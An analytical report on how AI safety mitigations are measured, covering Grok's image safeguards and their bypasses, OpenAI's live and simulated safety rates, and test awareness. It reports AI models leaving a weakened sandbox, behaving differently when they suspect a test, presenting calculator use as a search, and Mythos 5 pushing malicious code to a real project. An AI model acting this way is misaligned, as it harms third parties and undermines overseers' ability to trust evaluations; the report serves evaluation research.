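Matthews reports that on 15 January, staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could still use Grok to undress people in photographs. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told WIRED magazine that Grok's website produced photorealistic nudity that Grok on X did not.

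Diciu, writing for the radio station LBC, reports that Guardian journalists used the standalone tool to turn photos of fully clothed women into clips of the women stripping to bikinis. They could then post the clips on X, with no sign that anyone moderated them. X had therefore stopped its own Grok account from posting such material, but users could still make it in the app and post it on X themselves.

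The Verge also ran a nearly controlled comparison. A reporter gave Grok photos of himself and asked it to remove his clothes in the app, in the chat on X and on the website. All three complied for free, and the website didn't require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that xAI may have protected only women. One man's photos are too little evidence of that, especially since the Guardian had obtained images of women after the announcement.

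Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account on X now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A tester who counted only bikini images would have given it a nearly perfect score.

A single successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, however many other requests the system refuses. *Artificial Intelligence*, a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced feasible information for planning an attack after testers got past safeguards that had first stopped them. The tests do not measure how often these safeguards fail.

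### Reuters' two batches of requests

Reuters had nine reporters, six men and three women, test Grok and kept count of their attempts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the person had not consented, and sometimes that the person was shy or had suffered abuse. The stated lack of consent made the results easier to judge than the images in the large samples, where nobody knew who had consented to what.

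Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67 percent.

The apparent improvement could be due to chance. If Grok's true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 10 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.10). The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each batch for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 82 to 67 percent.

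The requests were not all independent either. In at least one case, a reporter followed a successful request with more extreme ones about the same person, so the evidence for a change is somewhat weaker than it appears.

The timing also complicates the comparison. The first batch began on the day X announced its new rules, so xAI may have changed Grok while the reporters were testing it. Reuters also asked the companies for comment five days before the second batch, so if the rate did fall, xAI might have fixed how Grok handled the particular kind of request Reuters had asked about. X and xAI didn't answer questions about what they had changed.

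The second batch is better evidence that the problem remained. The 95 percent interval for its compliance rate is about 52 to 80 percent, so Grok probably still complied with more than half of such requests two weeks after the announcement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, which suggests that xAI could have prevented these images with existing methods.

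Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave a generic error, no response, or pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. If those 17 were technical faults, Grok complied with 74 of the 81 requests it processed, or 91 percent. A filter that gives no explanation may have blocked some of the 17, but a safety rate that counts every missing picture as a success can overstate how well a mitigation works by including server errors.

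Reuters also reports that 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch included a warning that the person was vulnerable. In 17, the reporters told Grok that they would use the image to degrade the person. To tell whether such warnings made Grok more cautious, readers would need to know how many unsuccessful requests included them.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their figures describe milder images than some of those AI Forensics found. The Irish Examiner's report distinguishes Grok's public account, which no longer produced as many images, from the chatbot, which did. It doesn't give separate results for the app, the website and the chat on X.

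### What AI Forensics found people were making

Reuters wrote its own requests. AI Forensics instead examined images that users had made, first on X and then elsewhere.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of the public account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. This fall was much larger than the one Reuters measured, and it occurred on the public account, which xAI restricted most.

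Most of the decline must have happened before the rules that X announced on 14 January could have had much effect. Possible causes include the paywall and the block that xAI told the Canadian commissioner it had introduced on 8 January, but the sample can't separate their effects. A paywall could also lower the share by driving away people who wanted to undress strangers for free, even if Grok responded to each request as before.

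Fewer people were seeing such images in public threads on X, and for residual risk there, that result matters more than its cause. The cause does help predict whether the improvement will last. If a paywall caused most of the improvement, it could disappear when abusers pay or when X makes the feature free again.

On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Euronews) that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers also found that users could avoid the restrictions on X by going to the website or using the Grok Imagine tool directly.

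Outsiders can see output from the app and website only if a user shares a link, so these conversations were probably a sample of what people chose to share. A majority among them doesn't mean that most people used Grok for sexual images. Not every image was a violation, either, because xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the previous summer, and a nude picture of an invented adult would fit that purpose.

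Even without a representative sample, AI Forensics showed that the standalone product still made far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Some seemed to show minors, and AI Forensics reported these to French regulators.

### When requests move to another surface

The tests don't measure how much total harm fell, because people who met a restriction on X could go to the app or website. Suppose users send 1,000 requests a day to undress real people, 900 through a public account and 100 through an app. Both comply with 60 percent of requests, producing 600 unsafe images a day. The company then cuts the public account's rate to 5 percent but doesn't change the app.

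| What users do after the fix | Public account | App | Unsafe images | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 45 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 105 | 83% |
| 250 move to the app and 250 give up | 20 of 400 | 210 of 350 | 230 | 62% |
| 500 move to the app | 20 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 380 | 37% |
| All 900 move to the app | None | 600 of 1,000 | 600 | 0% |

In each of the first three cases, the company could truthfully announce that the unsafe rate of its public account had fallen by 92 percent. If a share m of the account's requests moves to the app and nobody gives up, there are 105 + 495m unsafe images. That total therefore depends at least as much on what users do as on how well the fix works.

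A private picture may do less harm than one posted under a woman's own photograph for all her followers to see, which is a good reason to fix the public account first. If a private image did a quarter as much harm as a public one, total harm in the third case would fall by 80 percent, even though the number of images would fall by only 37 percent. But a quarter may be too low, because the Guardian's test showed that a user could make the clip in private and then post it on X.

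Nobody has published how many people moved from X to the app in January 2026. xAI itself probably could not have calculated the total effect. When the Canadian commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes from the standalone product, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one.

### The companies' own figures

The companies gave little public evidence. X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. When Reuters and Euronews asked xAI about their findings, it replied "Legacy Media Lies".

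Euronews also asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January. Grok did not provide one and said xAI's new blocks were effective. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence that they work, and AI Forensics had collected explicit Grok images the day before.

The companies had to give more detail to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which published its findings on 11 June. In March, X had told the office that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office found this insufficient because X didn't say how many violations there had been before the cut. If that number were the Center's estimate of 3 million images in eleven days, half would still be about 136,000 images a day. The figure also covered only X, and xAI gave no measure of how well its safeguards worked on the standalone product.

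A halving also seems hard to reconcile with the fall from 53 percent to below 10 percent that AI Forensics measured. The two figures may measure different things. X could have counted violations that its staff confirmed, for example, whereas AI Forensics counted minimal attire, whether or not it broke a rule. Without X's definition and denominator, readers cannot use either figure to confirm the other.

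X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. This figure counts only posts that those users reported and X agreed to remove, so it can't be used to estimate how many such images people saw.

The commissioner also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures after they began to investigate on 28 December. Most of the 4.4 million images in the Times's count appeared during that time. Even an accurate safety rate measured after mitigation leaves out the harm done before the measures were introduced.

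After seeing the commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI said it had also improved its filters for requests to remove clothing and its detection of images of minors. It said it had stopped people without a subscription from making images or videos in the Imagine tab of the standalone product, and had limited what they could make in the chat tab. These restrictions extended a version of the January paywall to the standalone product, which xAI had originally left free.

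The companies refused to suspend the image tool pending proof that its safeguards were sufficient. The commissioner accepted that they had added several layers of protection but did not consider the complaint resolved, because they had not shown that the protection worked. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the companies agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully solved the problem. The audits are to cover the public account, the chat on X and the standalone product, and to include statistics on how well the safeguards work. If the auditors test the same requests on all three, they could provide a fuller comparison than the January tests did.

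### Later findings and the reach of regulators

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a June WIRED investigation. Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had introduced since January appeared to have reduced undressing images of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Some users complained online about the stricter moderation.

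WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok, as well as explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. The deepfakes do not by themselves contradict the researchers, because hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones. The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of the researchers' impressions and users' complaints, without a repeat of Reuters' test to measure it.

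Regulators have also had trouble covering all the places where people can use Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. It then announced an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X with their own accounts and devices. Such an audit would cover the places X had promised to restrict, but not the standalone app and website, where testers had found the most explicit images.

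In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom also found during the investigation that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes reach pornography on X (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X fixed this separate problem after Ofcom raised it. As of 14 October, Ofcom had reached no finding on Grok and was still gathering evidence.

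The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's features into its network in the EU. The case is broader than whether Grok now refuses a given request, because it includes what X did before it launched the features. But it concerns Grok on X, so its outcome would not establish how safe the standalone app is. In early December, as an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect, Vergnolle called the case a critical test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it already had.

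## How test results compare with live use

Outsiders who test a live product see only a small part of what it does. The company has records of users' conversations, so it can check whether safety improved as much in use as in its tests. OpenAI has published two such comparisons, one covering ChatGPT's replies to people in distress and the other covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour over several releases.

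### An update for users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update aimed to improve replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania, thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or an unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated the change in live conversations, ran automated graders on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each problem, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies.

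| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Compliant replies on hard tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies, hard tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
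| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Out of every million weekly users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people are counted in more than one group.

OpenAI reported the improvement in live use only as a percentage reduction. A 65 percent reduction could mean that the share of undesired replies fell from 20 to 7 percent or from 2 to 0.7 percent, and the residual risk would be ten times higher in the first case. Canada's privacy commissioner made a similar complaint when X reported that it had halved Grok's violations without saying how many there had been.

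### Why the live and hard-test figures differ

The live figure is an estimate of how much less often people in these conversations got an undesired reply, while the hard-test score measures how the model handles conversations OpenAI picked because they were likely to go wrong.

Test results and live use can differ considerably even in how much improvement they show. For psychosis and mania, 11 percent of the original failures remained in the hard test, compared with 35 percent in live use. For emotional reliance, the figures were 6 and 20 percent. In both cases, predicting the live improvement from the test would have put the remaining problem at about a third of the size estimated from live use. The figures for self-harm were close, at 39 percent in the test and 35 percent in live use.

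The live figure can also include the effects of safeguards outside the model. OpenAI was already using a router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and it had expanded access to crisis hotlines. An estimate of residual risk in ChatGPT should include the effects of these measures. But people who use the model through another company's app, without the router, may not see the same improvement.

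The clinicians' ratings use GPT-4o as the baseline, while the other comparisons use an earlier GPT-5, so the smaller percentages in the clinicians' ratings don't contradict the larger ones. The ratings also provide a check that doesn't depend on an automated grader, although OpenAI drew the raters from the same network of clinicians that helped it define a good reply.

According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The October report put reliability above 95 percent on a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", a further measure for risks that become clear only over time. In its internal testing on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without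 the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little damage to ordinary use, but the result doesn't show how much they reduce harm.

### Uncertainty from clinicians and graders

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of replies they considered undesirable, which OpenAI did not publish. If they considered half undesirable, Cohen's κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68 percent by chance, and κ would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

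Disagreement between clinicians makes it hard to validate an automated grader. If OpenAI used one clinician's labels as the standard, a second clinician would appear wrong about a quarter of the time. A panel that discussed the difficult cases would give a better standard, but it could still be wrong about which reply helps a person most.

Grader errors could change the self-harm result noticeably. Suppose the grader caught 90 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of acceptable responses. Correcting the reported failure rates of 23 and 9 percent would then give true rates of about 21 and 5 percent, a fall of 78 percent instead of the reported 61. But if the new model's gentler style meant the grader caught only half of its failures, the true rate after the update would be about 9 percent and the fall only 58 percent. OpenAI's report doesn't give the error rates needed to choose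 between these estimates.

In live use, an automated system must find the relevant conversations before a grader can judge the replies. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis and the system finds them all, but also flags 1 in 10,000 of the others by mistake. The estimated share of such messages would then be about twice the true share.

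Missed conversations could matter more for the claimed improvement. If the system found 60 percent of the relevant conversations, and undesired replies fell by 65 percent in those but not in the rest, the overall fall would be 39 percent, assuming both groups had equal failure rates beforehand. The concern is plausible because subtle signs of distress are probably harder for both the detector and the chatbot to recognise.

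### Replaying past conversations

A live measurement comes too late for the people who got the bad replies. OpenAI has therefore developed a way to estimate live rates before release, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
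2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have automated graders check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same graders to live conversations and compare the rates.

Because the sample is random, most requests are ordinary, and each kind of misbehaviour appears about as often as it would in use. Testers can also look through the new replies for problems they had not thought of. In a retrospective trial, this revealed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search.

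The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. The team registered its forecasts for the last version, GPT-5.4, before the model's release in March 2026. It revised them in April after improving the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

### Hard tests against live rates

The same study provides a direct comparison between OpenAI's hard tests and live use. The table gives five examples, including both successes and failures.

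| Hazard and models compared | Unsafe replies to hard prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

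The hard test correctly showed an improvement on hate but overstated it. On sexual content, the test score improved while the live rate rose by two thirds, so a company that relied on that score to release GPT-5.2 would have wrongly believed it had reduced the problem.

Across 27 such comparisons, the hard tests got the direction of change right 16 times and the simulation 20 times. Among the 13 in which the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard tests were right 7 times and the simulation 12 times. Three of the hard tests' six mistakes on these larger changes concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism prompt, so the test couldn't detect any change, which is a weakness of any test with no failures.

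Forecasts of actual rates were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 would typically correspond to a live rate of about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

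The team had also predicted that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, in which each rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation is still useful even if its average error is no smaller, because a company can't use a forecast of no change to learn that a new model is worse.

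The forecasts were poor in the three categories closest to the October 2025 report:

| Undesired replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All three forecasts were wrong about whether the rate would rise or fall from its previous live level. The live rates for mental health and self-harm correspond to only about 36 and 26 cases in roughly 700,000 conversations, so those changes could be due to chance. The rise in emotional reliance is too large to be due to chance. Encouragement of unhealthy dependence became about 2.5 times as common, although the forecast was a slight fall.

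One possible reason is that the simulation replaces only the last reply. Dependence can build up over many exchanges, and the older model wrote all the earlier replies. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the live one, which better engineering could reduce.

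These rates can't be used to check OpenAI's October claim that undesired self-harm replies fell by 65 percent. They cover reasoning models, not the default one, and measure the share of all replies that gave unsafe help with self-harm, whereas the October figure counts any reply that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. In a typical category in the study, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. Part of an improvement seen in live use after an update may therefore come from a change in what people were asking.

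A good match between forecast and live rates also doesn't mean that the grader is accurate. GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets of replies, so if it missed half of the unsafe ones in each set, the rates would match just as well. False alarms are another problem at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 reply in 20,000 would produce a rate of 5 per 100,000 from false alarms alone, which is nearly the whole mental-health figure.

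### When a model suspects a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Models can easily recognise most conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of live conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones made by replaying real conversations. Replaying therefore removes most of the clues that identify a test, but a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one.

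Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November 2026 results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. However, its output included suspicions that it was being tested more often than the output of other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

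The lower rate is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in this test. How much of the improvement extends to real use depends on how often the model suspected a test and how that affected its behavior. Suppose it went out of bounds only when it did not suspect a test. If it suspected one in half of the scenarios, its rate in the other half would be 6.2 percent, still far below 39 percent. If it suspected one in 92 percent of them, its rate in the rest would be about 39 percent, and suspicion could account for the whole improvement. That assumption is extreme, since a model may well behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

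The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That figure doesn't belong in the calculation above, because it comes from a different test and because considering a possibility is weaker than acting on it, but it is a reason not to assume that suspicion is rare.

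Anthropic's audits suggest that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects their choices. According to Cheema, the share of transcripts in which this awareness shaped a choice rose from 32 to 43 percent across four recent models.

A mitigation may itself contribute to the gap between test results and live use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports that some alignment training of OpenAI's o3 model at least doubled its awareness of being tested. If training meant to improve a model's behavior also makes it more aware of being tested, its rate of bad behavior can fall more in tests than in live use.

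### The replay of a real incident

An AISI cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026 provides some evidence about real behaviour. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

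One explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 mistook the target for part of the exercise, since it had referred to the people involved as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation and editing the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. With about four added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and cause harm. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16.

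An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect. With that instruction added to the summary, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 30 percent). This suggests that a clear prohibition is a useful but unreliable mitigation.

The replay weakens the common argument that bad test results can be dismissed because the model recognized the test as harmless. Evidence that the target was real changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. However, the replay was itself a simulation, so the model may have had unstated doubts that the target was real.

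The result doesn't resolve the question about Mythos 5.2, because believing that a target is fake is different from suspecting that one's own conduct is being tested. A simulated test might overstate the risk if the model is more willing to attack a target it thinks is fake, or understate the risk if the model is more careful because it suspects a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 took the attack to its last stage in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

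According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. Both may have contributed. The newer models' written reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is some evidence for training. Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles. But written reasons can be incomplete, and a stronger test would keep the task the same while varying how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

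Deployment simulation helps only partly here, because ordinary chats rarely give a model the chance to do anything like this. Williams and colleagues extended the method to about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, using a second model to imitate the tools. Once that second model had enough information about the original task, another model did no better than chance at telling real records from simulated ones. The method still works only if the past tasks contained an opportunity for harm.

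### What live records leave out

OpenAI's live figures are rates of undesired replies. They don't measure harm, because conversation logs don't show what happens after the user stops typing. Someone in crisis may get a reply that follows every guideline and still hurt themselves, while someone else may ignore a dangerous reply and come to no harm. To estimate harm from these rates, OpenAI would need evidence from outside ChatGPT, such as medical records or follow-up interviews.

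Privacy limits which conversations a company can study. The replay research covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. People may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat for a subject such as suicide, so the sample may miss some of the most relevant conversations.

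Large samples of records from live use can miss rare failures, just as sets of test prompts can. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a rate of once in 200,000, a billion messages would still contain 5,000 failures.

Privacy also keeps outsiders from seeing the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data is often available only to the company that built the model. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts picked the safer of two models 64 percent of the time. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to look for large problems, but not to confirm that a mitigation had cut a rate by a quarter.

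OpenAI also decides what counts as a failure. It wrote the guidelines that define a desirable reply, used them to train the model and then scored the model against them. Clinicians reviewed the definitions, which makes them more credible, but if the guidelines were wrong, a model could learn them perfectly and still serve users badly.

A change of definition can also look like an improvement. Suppose 1,000 severe conversations include 100 bad replies, a rate of 10 percent. If the company widens the category to include 4,000 milder conversations with 40 bad replies, the rate falls by 72 percent, to 2.8 percent, although no reply has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still refining its definitions.

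Companies can reduce this problem by committing publicly to their definitions, graders and forecasts before they look at the results, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. The registration also made a mistake visible. The team had recorded GPT-5.2's live rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. The team published the correction.
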